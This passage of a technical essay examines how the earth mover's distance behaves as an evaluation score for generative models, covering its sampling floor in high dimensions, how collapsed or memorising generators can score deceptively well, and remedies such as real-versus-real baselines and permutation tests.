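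Hung estimated the floor by simulating 1,000 pairs of uniform samples at each of seven sizes from 20 to 2,000 points, in one, two and three dimensions. The average EMD was always positive, fell as the samples grew and was larger in higher dimensions. The arguments above imply that in one dimension, the average EMD between two uniform samples of n points is about 0.443/√n, or 0.099 for 20 points and 0.0099 for 2,000. In three dimensions, a slightly sharper ball count gives a floor of at least 0.17 for 20 points and 0.037 for 2,000. Increasing the number of points a hundredfold therefore cuts the floor tenfold in one dimension but only about 4.6-fold in three.

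Categorical data have the same problem. In another of Hung's simulations, each data point was a combination of up to six attributes with three levels each, as in a survey experiment on hypothetical candidates, which gives up to 729 combinations. With 50 to 500 points per group, the floor rose as Hung added attributes, although both groups always came from the same distribution. When there are far more categories than points, two samples have almost no categories in common. If every pair of categories is also one unit apart, the floor approaches 1, the largest possible distance.

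### Twenty dimensions

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured the floor in a setting closer to model evaluation. They drew pairs of samples from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, with 10 to 10,000 points per sample, and averaged the EMD over many pairs at each size. The average fell extremely slowly as the sample size grew. By extrapolating a straight-line fit of log EMD against log sample size, they estimated that reducing the EMD to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ points per sample, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁰.

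Extending a line from 10⁴ to 10²⁰ points is a large extrapolation, but the ball count supports the conclusion. A ball of radius r holds at most r²⁰/3.7 billion of this Gaussian's mass, even at the centre, where the density is highest. With 10,000 points, the floor is therefore at least 1.8, while a typical draw lies about 4.4 from the centre. The same calculation shows that the floor cannot reach 0.1 with fewer than about 10²⁹ points, so the estimate of 10²⁰ is, if anything, far too low. Even the largest matchings in the previous section had only a few million points a side.

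Without assumptions about the data, no method of estimating the distribution from samples can avoid this problem. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, cite a lower bound on the W2 error of any algorithm that estimates a distribution from n samples. For each algorithm, there is some distribution on the unit cube for which the error is at least on the order of n^(−1/d). Reaching an error of ε can therefore take a number of samples exponential in d.

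Park and colleagues show that if the density has smoothness τ, roughly the number of derivatives it has, the best possible W1 error in d > 2 dimensions shrinks like n^(−(τ+1)/(2τ+d)). In 20 dimensions with τ = 8 that is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times the data instead of the roughly one million times needed without smoothness. An estimator has to use the smoothness to reach this rate. The plain EMD between two sets of points does not, so its floor still shrinks like n^(−1/20).

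### The lemma of Arora and colleagues

The rates describe what happens as n grows with d fixed. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied the case where d is large and n is only polynomial in d, such as d² or d³. They took a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so that the expected squared length of a draw is 1. They proved that the EMD between this Gaussian and a sample of it is at least 1.1.

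The proof needs only the distance between two independent draws x and y:

1. The difference x − y is also Gaussian, with variance 2/d in each coordinate, so its expected squared length is 2. A typical pair of draws is therefore about √2, or 1.41, apart.
2. The squared length is a sum of d independent terms, so in high dimensions it rarely strays far from its average. The probability that a pair is closer than 1.2 shrinks exponentially with d.
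3. For a new draw y and m sample points, the probability that at least one of them lies within 1.2 of y is at most m times that tiny number. If m is polynomial in d, the product still goes to zero.
4. Almost all of the Gaussian's mass therefore lies at least 1.2 from every sample point. All of it has to travel to some sample point, so the EMD is at least 1.2 times a fraction close to 1, which is more than 1.1.

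The same reasoning applies to every pair of points with one from each sample. The distance between the populations is zero, but the distance between the samples is above 1.1 with high probability. Matching the points at random would give an average distance of about 1.41 per pair, so even the best matching reduces it only a little.

The written proof allows the sample points to be "fixed arbitrarily", which is too broad. A point at the Gaussian's mean is only a distance of about 1 from a typical draw, so the points have to come from the Gaussian.

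The lemma holds for large d. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that two draws are closer than 1.2 is at most about 3 in 100 billion, so with a million sample points, at most about 0.003% of the mass is expected to lie within 1.2 of one. In 100 dimensions, however, about 1.6% of pairs are that close, so with several hundred points most of the mass lies within 1.2 of a sample point and the proof no longer works. The floor still falls very slowly in 100 dimensions because of the n^(−1/d) rate.

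The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN objective approximates, does no better on this test. A continuous distribution gives no mass to individual points, so the divergence between the Gaussian and any finite sample of it is log 2, the largest possible value. Increasing the sample size doesn't reduce it, whereas the EMD does eventually fall.

Arora and colleagues avoid the floor by restricting f. If f must be a neural network with p parameters, there are far fewer functions to choose from, and about p/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the difference between a sample and its distribution below ε. This is why their lemma doesn't contradict the success of the Wasserstein GAN, which trains with such a network. But this weaker distance can't distinguish the real distribution from a set of about p/ε² fixed points, so it can miss a severe lack of variety.

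### Intrinsic dimension

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the floor shrank like n^(−1/3072), halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. But the number of balls needed to cover the data depends on the space the data occupy, not on the number of coordinates. A curve of length 1 takes about 1/ε balls of diameter ε to cover, whether it lies in a plane or winds through 3,072 dimensions. A surface takes about (1/ε)², and in general the exponent is the intrinsic dimension.

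Weed and Bach make this precise by counting the balls needed to cover all but a small fraction of the mass, so a few stray points do not raise the dimension. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and have a density on it, with d above 2, the distance from a sample of n points to its distribution shrinks at essentially the rate n^(−1/d), regardless of the number of coordinates in the surrounding space. The same rate holds for convex sets of dimension d and for some fractals.

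Stanczuk and colleagues ran their simulation in 20 dimensions because research they cite suggests that CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, could have an intrinsic dimension of around 20. That estimate depends on the method used. Even if it is right, the floor for these images is lower than 3,072 coordinates would suggest but still high, and doubling the number of samples would lower it by only about 3.4%.

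### Different rates at different sample sizes

The dimension of real data usually depends on the scale at which it is measured. A dataset with ten classes of images looks like ten points at a coarse scale, ten low-dimensional surfaces at a finer scale, and a cloud of pixel noise at a very fine scale. Weed and Bach show that the distance between two samples from the same distribution can fall quickly with sample size while the samples are too small to resolve the fine structure, then more slowly as they grow larger.

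If a distribution's support lies inside m small balls of radius Δ and has a total diameter of at most 1, the average distance from a sample of n points to the distribution is at most 12√(m/n) in any number of dimensions, as long as n is at most m/(2Δ)². For ten modes of radius 0.01, this fast rate holds up to 25,000 samples. Until then, the main error is that, by chance, each mode's share of the sample differs slightly from its true probability, as in low dimensions. Moving points within a mode adds at most 0.02, the mode's width, to the distance. Once the error between modes has shrunk to about that width, the distance falls at the slow n^(−1/d) rate. Weed and Bach prove a similar bound for mixtures of narrow Gaussians.

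They also treat data that lie close to a low-dimensional set but not exactly on it. If every point lies within ε of a set of dimension d, with d above 2, the rate is n^(−1/d) for all n up to (3ε)^(−d). With d = 5 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 41 million samples. Beyond it, the noise starts to affect the rate, and if the noise spreads in 1,000 directions, the rate eventually becomes n^(−1/1000).

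Measuring the floor at a few sample sizes and extending the line, as Stanczuk and colleagues did, works reasonably well for a plain Gaussian. For clustered data, the slope between 1,000 and 10,000 points may be much steeper than the slope at a million, in which case the extended line predicts a floor that is too low. Weed and Bach construct distributions for which the floor's decline slows at almost any chosen sequence of sample sizes, so a few measurements cannot rule out a later slowdown.

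### When one distribution is simpler than the other

When a model's distribution differs from the data distribution, the sample EMD is still an inaccurate estimate of the population distance, but the size of the error depends on the simpler of the two distributions.

The dual form explains why. Once the values of f are fixed at the points the model can generate, the dual objective is largest when f is as high at the real points as the slope limit allows. At a real point x, that highest value is the minimum of f(y) + d(x, y) over all the points y that the model can generate, so the values at the model's points determine f everywhere else. If the model's output has an intrinsic dimension of 10, the functions to choose among are therefore no more varied than functions of slope at most 1 in 10 dimensions, even if the real data have 50. The error then shrinks like n^(−1/10). The same argument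 applies when the real data are the simpler side.

This situation is common. The intrinsic dimension of a GAN's output cannot exceed the number of random inputs its generator takes, and Stanczuk and colleagues note that practitioners often use 100 or more, well above their figure of 20 for the intrinsic dimension of the images. With fewer than 20 inputs, the output would have a lower intrinsic dimension than the images.

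The extreme case is a model that always produces the same point. The EMD is then the average distance from the real points to that point, and its sampling error is of order 1/√n in any dimension. If the data are the 20-dimensional Gaussian and the model always outputs its centre, the population distance is about 4.4, and 100 real points are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07. For a perfect model the population distance is 0, but the EMD between 10,000 real and 10,000 generated points is at least 1.8. The error therefore depends on the model, so subtracting one sampling floor from every score does not correct it.

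## Which models the score favours in high dimensions

The sampling floor adds a lot to the score of a perfect model but almost nothing to the score of a model whose outputs are all alike. In high dimensions this difference can exceed the true gap in quality, in which case the worse model gets the lower earth mover's distance.

### Always outputting the mean

Suppose the real data come from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, so the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An evaluator compares 10,000 real points with 10,000 generated ones. The squared length of a real point is the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates, each with mean 1, so nearly all real points have length close to √1000 ≈ 31.6.

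A model that always outputs the mean scores 31.6, the average distance from the real points to the mean. The population distance is also 31.6, so the score is accurate in this case.

A perfect model draws fresh points from the same Gaussian. As in the lemma of Arora and colleagues, two independent draws are typically √2 times as far from each other as from the centre, which is a distance of 44.7 here. Each real point can be matched with any of 10,000 generated points, but this reduces the distance only slightly, because the distances from one real point to all the generated points have a standard deviation of only about 0.87. The nearest lies about 3.8 standard deviations below the average, at 41.4. The EMD can't be lower than the average distance from a real point to its nearest generated point, so the perfect model scores at least 41.4, 31% worse than the model that never varies.

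Models between these extremes show the same pattern. Each model in the table below draws from a Gaussian with the right mean but multiplies every coordinate by a constant, called its spread. The lower end of each range is the average distance to the nearest generated point, and the upper end is the average distance between points matched at random.

| Spread of the model's output | Population distance | EMD with 10,000 points a side |
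|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the mean) | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 33.5 to 35.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 37.7 to 40.5 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 | 41.4 to 44.7 |

As the model improves, the population distance falls to zero but the score rises, so an evaluator who picked the lowest score would pick the worst of the four models.

For any distribution with finite variance, not only Gaussians, the root-mean-square distance between two independent draws is √2 times the root-mean-square distance from a draw to the mean. Under random matching, a perfect model therefore scores about 41% worse than a model that always outputs the mean. Optimal matching can only close this gap by pairing real points with nearby generated ones, and in high dimensions there are hardly any.

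If the data have several well-separated modes, a model that always outputs the overall mean scores badly, because all the mass has to travel from the mean to the modes. But a model that outputs only the centre of each mode, in the right proportions, can beat a perfect model for the reason above, even though it shows mode collapse without mode dropping. So a high-dimensional score can correctly penalise a missing mode and still reward a model for losing all the variety within the modes.

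### How many samples restore the right order

With enough samples, the floor drops below the score of the mean-output model. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, nearly all points lie about √d from the centre, so the mean-output model scores about √d. A perfect model does better only if there are enough samples for the matching to pair a typical real point with a generated point closer than √d. Two points that are √d from the centre and √d from each other form an equilateral triangle with the centre, so the generated point has to lie within 60° of the real point, as seen from the centre.

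The share of all directions that lie within 60° of a given one shrinks by a factor of about √3/2, or 0.866, with every added dimension. The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly like 1.155^d, which is a factor of ten for every 16 dimensions. Including the slower-growing terms gives these estimates, which are good only to within a factor of a few:

| Dimension | Points a side before a perfect model scores better than the mean |
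|---|---|
| 20 | about 100 |
| 50 | about 10,000 |
| 100 | about 20 million |
| 200 | about 50 trillion |
| 1,000 | about 10⁶⁴ |

With 10,000 points in each sample, the score starts to rank models in the wrong order at around 50 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, a correct ranking requires more points than the largest matching computed so far. For real data, the relevant dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variance, which may be far smaller than the number of coordinates.

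An evaluator can check for the problem without a generative model by comparing the average distance from the real points to their mean with the EMD between two separate real samples of the size in use. The average distance can be computed without matching. If it is lower than the EMD, the score can't be trusted to penalise a lack of variety.

### Average faces and cluster centres

Stanczuk and colleagues ran this check on Gaussians and on photographs, averaging the EMD over 100 batches of real data. For Gaussians, a batch of copies of the mean scored better than a fresh batch of real points once the dimension passed about 15, which matches the estimate above for batches of a few dozen points.

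On CelebA face photographs, with distances measured between raw pixels, a batch that repeated the average face scored 47.91. A batch of cluster centres, each a blurred blend of similar faces, scored 39.44. A batch of real faces scored higher, and therefore worse, than either.

Stanczuk and colleagues prove that a distribution on k cluster centres, each weighted by the share of the data nearest to it, is closer to the dataset in W1 than any other distribution on k points, including any batch of k real images. The optimal transport plan sends each real point to the nearest of the k points, so the best k points are those that minimise the average distance to the nearest point. Geometric k-medians clustering looks for exactly these points. The theorem compares the centres with the whole dataset, whereas an evaluator compares them with a sample of it, but the CelebA result suggests that the same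 ordering holds for samples.

The same reversal occurs when an evaluator uses single flips to score models of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With heads and tails one unit apart, the average EMD is 0.48 for a model with the correct probabilities but 0.40 for one that always predicts heads. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Bellemare and colleagues from 2017. The error disappears quickly as the number of flips grows, but removing it in high dimensions takes the sample sizes in the table above.

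### Training a generator on an accurate estimate

If blurred averages get the lowest sample scores, a generator trained to minimise such a score should produce them. Stanczuk and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training the same kind of network with different estimates of the distance.

The experiments compared two ways of training a Wasserstein GAN to generate faces. The standard recipe, which penalises the critic network whenever its slope strays from 1, estimated the EMD poorly. In a separate test on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the exact EMD was 41.21, and the critic's estimate was still about ten times too small after 300,000 updates. The second method uses the slope limit to compute the critic's values on one batch directly from its values on the other, and its loss closely followed the exact EMD between batches. The faces from the standard recipe looked realistic,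 while those from the more accurate method were very blurry and resembled the k-medians centres.

Small batches were one possible cause, so they used strong entropic regularisation to remove the sampling error. With ε = 100, the debiased Sinkhorn divergence between two samples of a 20-dimensional Gaussian was close to zero by 500 points. But a generator trained with ε = 1,000 still produced images like the k-medians centres. Finally, they dropped the critic and computed the Sinkhorn divergence directly on every batch, with ε from 0.01 to 100. On CelebA, this gave blurry images with little variety at every setting, although it had worked for other researchers on eight clusters in the plane.

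Stanczuk and colleagues conclude that the main problem is measuring distance between pixels, and that Wasserstein GANs work well because their critics do not approximate the EMD. The runs with strong regularisation are evidence that small batches are not the only cause. But strong regularisation also spreads each point's mass over many partners, which changes the generator's training objective. None of the runs used a feature space, so the experiments do not show whether an accurate estimate would give sharp images there, a question the paper lists as future work.

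Most evaluators don't train on the score, but using it to choose between hundreds of checkpoints or hyperparameter settings also optimises it, though less thoroughly. The choice will therefore drift towards models with too little variety.

### The memorising generator

A generator can also fail by memorising and reproducing its training set. Arora and colleagues point out that such a model scores close to zero against that set when the generated sample is large enough, although its population distance from the true distribution is large. In their high-dimensional Gaussian example, that distance is above 1, while a typical draw lies only about 1 from the centre.

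In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose there are 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points that the model never saw:

| Model | EMD to training set | EMD to held-out set | Population distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | at least 41.4 | at least 41.4 | 0 |
| Always the mean | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Outputs each training point once | 0 | at least 41.4 | at least 41.4 |

Against the held-out set, the memorising model scores the same as a perfect model, because its output is also an independent sample of the Gaussian. One can detect copying by scoring the same generated sample against a random part of the training set and against a held-out set of equal size, then subtracting one score from the other. If the model has learned only the distribution, the difference averages zero, because its output doesn't depend on which points were in the training set. A training score clearly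 below the held-out score means that the model has copied.

The sizes have to match because the floor depends on both. The result also depends on how much of the training set the evaluator uses. A memorising model that draws at random from its 10,000 stored points will repeat some and miss about 37% of them, which puts its training score at about 15 or 16 instead of 0, still far below 41.4. But if the model has stored 100,000 points and the evaluator compares 10,000 outputs with 10,000 random training points, only about one reference point in ten has a copy among the outputs. The gap between the two scores then shrinks to about a tenth of the floor. With a million stored points, the gap would be about 1% of the floor. For this test, the reference should cover as much of the training set as the solver allows.

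A zero difference doesn't show that the model is good, since the mean-output model passes too.

Researchers who generate tabular data (rows of a spreadsheet) routinely score their models against both the training set and the test set. In *Generating and Imputing Tabular Data via Diffusion and Flow-based Gradient-Boosted Trees*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Fatras and Kachman (2023) split each of 27 datasets into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and computed the Wasserstein distance to both parts. They also scored the training data itself as though a model had generated it. This entry, which they call the oracle, is equivalent to a generator that memorises its training data. Their best method, Forest-Flow, nearly matched the oracle's distance to the test set. New real data and copied training data would both score about as well, so the distance to the training set is needed to tell them apart.

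Their training sets are four times as large as their test sets, so the raw distances to the two aren't directly comparable. They instead rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks. Among eight methods, TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, fell from an average rank of 2.7 on training distance to 3.4 on test distance, while Forest-Flow improved from 1.8 to 1.4.

Cresswell and Kim (2024), in *Scaling Up Diffusion and Flow-based XGBoost Models*, repeated the comparison with twelve methods on the same 27 datasets. TabDDPM's average rank worsened from 4.9 on the training sets to 6.4 on the test sets, as one would expect if the model stays too close to its training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the standard errors are 0.9 and 0.7 and a rank also changes when other methods improve. The choice of reference set changed which method ranked best. Of the two enlarged versions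 of Forest-Flow, the one that builds separate decision trees for each column led on the training sets (1.7 against 2.8), while the one whose trees predict all the columns together led on the test sets (1.9 against 2.3).

### A test on 2,000 images

In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested the scores by building sample sets with known faults and checking whether each score got worse. They used CelebA faces and bedroom photographs from the LSUN dataset, with 2,000 images in each set and five repeats of every experiment. They computed the Wasserstein distance both between raw pixels and between features from ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet.

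One experiment imitated mode collapse using two separate sets of 2,000 real images, with the whole training data grouped into 50 clusters. In one set, the images from more and more clusters were replaced with their cluster's centre. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets, computed on pixels, fell as more clusters collapsed, so the collapsed set scored better than an untouched set of real photographs. Computed on ResNet features, the distance rose, as it should.

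The pixel result is what we would expect from the k-medians theorem. The feature result probably comes from how the network represents averaged images. In pixel space, the average of a cluster of faces is close to all of them. But that average is a blurry image, and a network trained on sharp photographs can give it features unlike those of any real face.

To simulate mode dropping, they removed whole clusters from one set and replaced them with random images from the remaining clusters. This time the Wasserstein distance rose in both spaces. Every image was still a real photograph with its full variety, so the sampling error stayed about the same and the missing clusters raised the score.

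The pixel-based distance also did poorly in other tests. Replacing a growing share of the real images with output from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, hardly changed it, even when every image was generated. Shifting real images by up to 4 pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees raised the pixel-based distance but left the feature-based one almost constant.

Xu and colleagues compared one set of real images with another real set and with a DCGAN set, at a range of sample sizes. Even in feature space, the Wasserstein distance did not separate DCGAN images from real photographs with fewer than 1,000 images, while FID and two other scores did so with far fewer. At 2,000 images, all the scores took about 8 seconds to compute on a graphics card of the time, and most of that went on extracting features. The Wasserstein distance became too slow at larger sizes, though newer solvers can handle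 larger sets.

To test whether the Wasserstein distance detects memorisation, they mixed copied training images with unseen ones and scored the mixture against both the training set and a validation set. The gap between the two scores widened as the share of copies grew, so this comparison works on images too. They then used two other scores to look for the same gap in GANs trained on 180,000, 2,000 and 10 faces, and found it only with 10. They report that GANs struggled to memorise even 50 images. These were GANs from 2018, so the result is not evidence that other kinds of model don't memorise.

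Xu and colleagues concluded that the Wasserstein distance works in a suitable feature space, but is less attractive than the alternatives because it needs many samples and a lot of computation.

### Choosing the ground distance

All of these results depend on the measure of distance between two points. For images, the evidence favours measuring distance between features from a neural network. The choice of network seems to matter less than whether it is trained. Xu and colleagues got very similar results from VGG and Inception, but a ResNet with random weights made the Wasserstein distance unstable from run to run. The number of features may matter too. On CIFAR-10, features from a classifier trained on that dataset also separated real from generated images well, especially for the Wasserstein distance, and the scores seemed to vary less than with the ImageNet network. Xu and colleagues suggest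 this could be simply because the CIFAR-10 classifier had 64 features instead of 512, which fits the effect of dimension on the floor.

There is usually no pretrained network for tables, so the evaluator has to choose how to scale the columns. If income runs to 200,000 and age to 100, unscaled Euclidean distance depends almost entirely on income, and a model that shuffles the ages at random would score almost as well as one that doesn't. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues use the Gower distance, in which every column contributes between 0 and 1. A numeric column contributes the absolute difference divided by the column's range, and a categorical column contributes 1 if the two rows differ and 0 if they agree.

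With this scaling, one billionaire in the income column stretches its range so far that everyone else's income looks almost the same. The scaling also gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an important one, and each column that varies independently of the rest adds to the dimension and so raises the floor.

For data on curved spaces, such as positions on a sphere, one can measure distance along the surface, in a straight line through the surrounding space, or after flattening the surface around one point. *How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds* compares these options and finds that the choice changes the value of W1 but rarely the ranking of models. It recommends reporting which distance was used as part of the metric, which would be sensible for any data.

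The same paper finds that W1 keeps responding to added noise in high dimensions, while the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based score that Xu and colleagues recommended over it, loses sensitivity. The two papers test different faults. Adding noise to a model's output raises both the population distance and the sampling error, so W1 rises as it should. Collapse raises the population distance but lowers the sampling error, so W1 can fall as the model gets worse, even though it passes the noise test.

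Switching from W1 to W2 doesn't prevent the reversal. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the mean-output model's W2 is also 31.6, and a perfect model's is still at least 41.4, because W2 is never smaller than W1. The switch does change which kind of collapse scores best. Suppose 90% of the data sit at 0 and 10% at 10, so the mean is 1, and a model can output only one value. Under W1, the best output is 0, which ignores the small mode and scores 1, against 1.8 for the mean. Under W2, the best output is the mean, which lies between the modes and resembles neither. It scores 3.0, against 3.16 for an output of 0.

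### What feature spaces cannot repair

A feature space changes which points count as close, but the k-medians theorem and the √2 argument about the mean hold for any set of vectors, including ResNet features. A model whose images had features near the centre of each cluster could therefore still beat a perfect model at the same sample size. The collapsed images of Xu and colleagues scored badly, possibly because blurred averages are easy for the network to recognise. A generator that produced the same sharp, typical bedroom every time would be a harder test, and the EMD in 512 dimensions might not detect the collapse with 2,000 images.

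Feature distances also miss changes that barely affect the network's features. The ResNet features barely changed when images were rotated by up to 15 degrees, so a model that tilted its faces within that range would get almost the same score as one that drew them upright. If the tilt matters, as it might in medical images, the evaluator needs a different network or a separate check. The same insensitivity helps detect memorisation, because training images reproduced with small shifts are far from the originals in pixel distance but close in feature distance.

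Finally, what the network captures depends on its training data. Xu and colleagues tested two older scores, the Inception Score and the Mode Score, which use the classifier's final class probabilities. These scores hardly changed when almost every cluster was missing, probably because faces and bedrooms don't fit the ImageNet classes. Features from an earlier layer of the same network worked much better on the same photographs, but they were also learned from ImageNet and may miss some of the variation in data that look nothing like photographs.

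## Judging a score against the level expected by chance

An EMD is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the value a perfect model would get on the same number of points. In the setting of Halmos and colleagues, two halves of the real ImageNet collection scored 18.97 against each other, so a generator that scored 20 would be close to the chance level, even though 20 looks poor on its own. Evaluators can estimate this level in several ways. The fastest takes one extra run of the solver, and the most ambitious is meant to remove the sampling error from the score.

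### Scoring real data against real data

1. Take n real points that the model never saw as the reference set, and m other real points, where m is the number of samples the model will generate.
2. Compute the EMD between the two real sets.
3. Compute the EMD between the reference set and m generated samples, with the same ground distance, solver and settings.
4. Repeat with a few fresh random splits and report both averages.

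The m other real points can come from the training data, because they are still independent of the reference set. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues reported an oracle baseline of this kind, scoring the training data against the test set.

If the model scores clearly above the baseline, its distribution differs from the data. If the two scores are close, the evaluator can conclude only that samples of this size do not separate the model from real data. A score clearly below the baseline means that the model either has too little variety, like the mean-output model that scored 31.6 when real data would score at least 41.4, or has copied points from the reference set.

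The chance level has to be computed with the same sample sizes as the score. A common shortcut is to split the reference set into halves and score one against the other, but Hung shows that this gives the wrong baseline. For two tight modes, the true chance level between N reference points and M generated ones is ½√(1 + N/M) times the split-half value, so the two agree only when M is a third of N. Hung's example is a study by Cummins (2026) that compared the survey answers of 85 people with about 85 answers from a language model, using 2,000 random half-splits of the human answers as the benchmark. With equal numbers of reference and generated points, the split-half value is about 41% too high, so a flawed model could pass. It is about 40% too low with 10,000 reference points and 1,000 generated ones, so a perfect model could fail.

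A baseline also helps explain why a score has stopped improving. Spence, Liaudat and colleagues (2026), in *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels*, trained networks to restore blurred handwritten digits and tested versions with 4 to 64 processing steps on 10,000 digits. Their sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional distances over many projections of the data, fell from 9.53 at 4 steps to 6.72 at 32 steps, then rose slightly to 6.95 at 64 (all in units of 10⁻⁵). Between 32 and 64 steps, a W2 distance between features from a small encoder network still improved from 0.54 to 0.35 (in units of 10⁻²), and so did most of the other scores. A score that levels off while the others improve may have reached the level expected by chance. Computing it between two sets of real data of the same sizes would show whether it has.

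### Dividing by the natural spread of the data

An EMD can also be compared with the standard deviation of the data. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, trained a diffusion model to imitate the monthly output of climate simulations. For each map cell and each of four variables, including temperature and rainfall, they computed the one-dimensional EMD between the emulated and simulated values and divided it by the standard deviation of the simulation's natural variability in that cell. They call the result the EMD-to-noise ratio and treat values below 0.5 as good agreement, which they describe as a practical heuristic. Most regions met this threshold, but rainfall did not where dry months alternate with very wet ones.

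The "noise" here is ordinary variation, not the sampling floor. The ratio measures whether an error is small compared with that variation, which may be what a user of climate projections needs, but it does not test whether chance could explain the error. Two samples of 1,000 points from the same Gaussian are typically about 0.06 standard deviations apart, so the threshold of 0.5 is more than eight times the level expected by chance. The chance level would reach 0.5 only if each sample had about 13 points.

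Comparing the EMD with the data's standard deviation is also a weak check on mode coverage. Suppose the data form two tight modes a distance D apart, with 10% of the data in the smaller one. The standard deviation is 0.3 D, and a model that puts all its samples in the larger mode has an EMD of 0.1 D. Its ratio is 0.33, which passes a threshold of 0.5. With two tight modes, a model can drop the smaller one and still pass whenever that mode holds less than 20% of the data.

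### The permutation test

Hung proposes a test that needs no extra real data. If the model is perfect, the labels "real" and "generated" carry no information, so shuffling them should not change the EMD systematically.

1. Compute the EMD between the n real points and the m generated ones.
2. Pool all n + m points.
3. Draw n of them at random to play the real sample, let the rest play the generated sample, and compute the EMD between the two groups.
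4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. Count how many shuffled EMDs are at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

If the model is perfect, every way of assigning the labels is equally likely, so the original EMD is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled ones. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This holds at any sample size and in any dimension, without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. It also holds for W2 or a Sinkhorn score if the evaluator uses the same solver and settings for every shuffle.

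A test with B shuffles requires solving B + 1 matchings. The evaluator can compute the distances among the pooled points once and select rows and columns for each shuffle, but every shuffle needs its own matching. On a machine that matches two samples of 2,000 points in one second, 500 shuffles take about eight minutes. With 10,000 points per sample, they take about 17 hours. Fewer shuffles still give a valid test, but the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles.

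Hung simulated the test with 500 shuffles. When both groups came from the same distribution, the test wrongly found a difference in 4.4%, 4.8% and 5.1% of runs across three settings, close to the intended 5%. The table gives the share of runs in which the test detected a real difference. The first three rows are for two-dimensional data. The last two are for 1,000 survey profiles per group, each a combination of six attributes with three levels.

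| Difference between the groups | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution shifted by 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 of its width | 25% | 55% | 83% |
| Same mean, different spread | 24% | 48% | 99% |
| More mass towards the extremes | 8% | 19% | 78% |
| All six attributes tilted towards higher levels | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| One attribute tilted | 11% | 35% | 100% |

A rejection lets the evaluator say that the model's distribution differs from the data, but a failure to reject is much less informative because the test missed most of the mild differences.

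The test can detect a collapsed model that scores better than the real-against-real baseline. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, with 10,000 real points and 10,000 copies of the mean, the observed EMD is 31.6. After shuffling, each group holds about 5,000 real points and 5,000 copies. The copies match each other at distance zero and the real points match each other at 41 to 45, so the shuffled EMD is about 21 or 22. The observed value is far above that, so the test rejects. The baseline fails here because it uses only real data, whereas the shuffled groups also include the model's identical points.

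A model that has memorised its training set scores far below every shuffled value when compared with that set, so evaluators should check both ends of the shuffled distribution.

Hung also describes conditions in which the test has almost no power. When the categories are all equally distant and far outnumber the points, the EMD is near its maximum for the true labels and for almost every shuffle, however different the two distributions are. An isolated outlier can dominate both the observed and the shuffled distances, and Hung recommends counting such points before trusting the size of a gap. Shuffling must also keep grouped data together. In surveys where each person rates several profiles, the evaluator should shuffle people. For a generator that makes ten images per prompt, that would mean moving each group of ten together.

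### Why a bootstrap interval keeps the bias

Many researchers put a bootstrap interval around an EMD instead. They resample each sample's points with replacement, recompute the distance about a thousand times, and report the range that holds 95% of the results. Hung found such intervals in several political science papers, some of which presented them as a way to deal with the upward bias.

The bootstrap treats the two samples as if they were the two populations, but the samples differ even when the populations are identical. Every redrawn pair starts from that gap, and redrawing adds more noise. For a perfect model in the 1,000-dimensional example, no real point lies near any generated one, so every bootstrap EMD falls between about 41 and 45. The resulting interval is narrow and excludes the true value of zero. Hung's simulations show the same effect on a smaller scale. With 50 or 500 uniformly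 distributed points per group in one to three dimensions, 2,000 bootstrap draws gave distributions shifted away from zero, more so in higher dimensions.

The usual bootstrap correction, twice the observed score minus the average bootstrap score, does little better. In the same example it gives at least 38, and in other cases it can give a negative value, which is impossible for a distance.

This matters little when the floor is tiny. One study that Hung lists compares 1,568 citizens with 4,321 elected representatives on a yes-or-no question. The floor there is at most about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a bootstrap interval around a distance of 0.2 would be reasonable.

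### Excess distances and z-scores

The average shuffled EMD also estimates the level expected by chance. Hung subtracts it from the observed EMD, sets any negative result to zero, and offers this excess EMD as a description to accompany the p-value. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction without the cut-off at zero, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled values to get a z-score. Its 448 tasks each ask a language model for a random draw from some distribution. It queries the model 100 times per task and compares the answers with 10,000 true draws, using 999 shuffles. An ordinary random number generator had an average z-score of about −0.08, close to the zero expected of a correct sampler. Nemotron-3-Super-120B, the model with the best overall accuracy on the benchmark, averaged between 5.9 and 7.4 on the text and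 code tasks.

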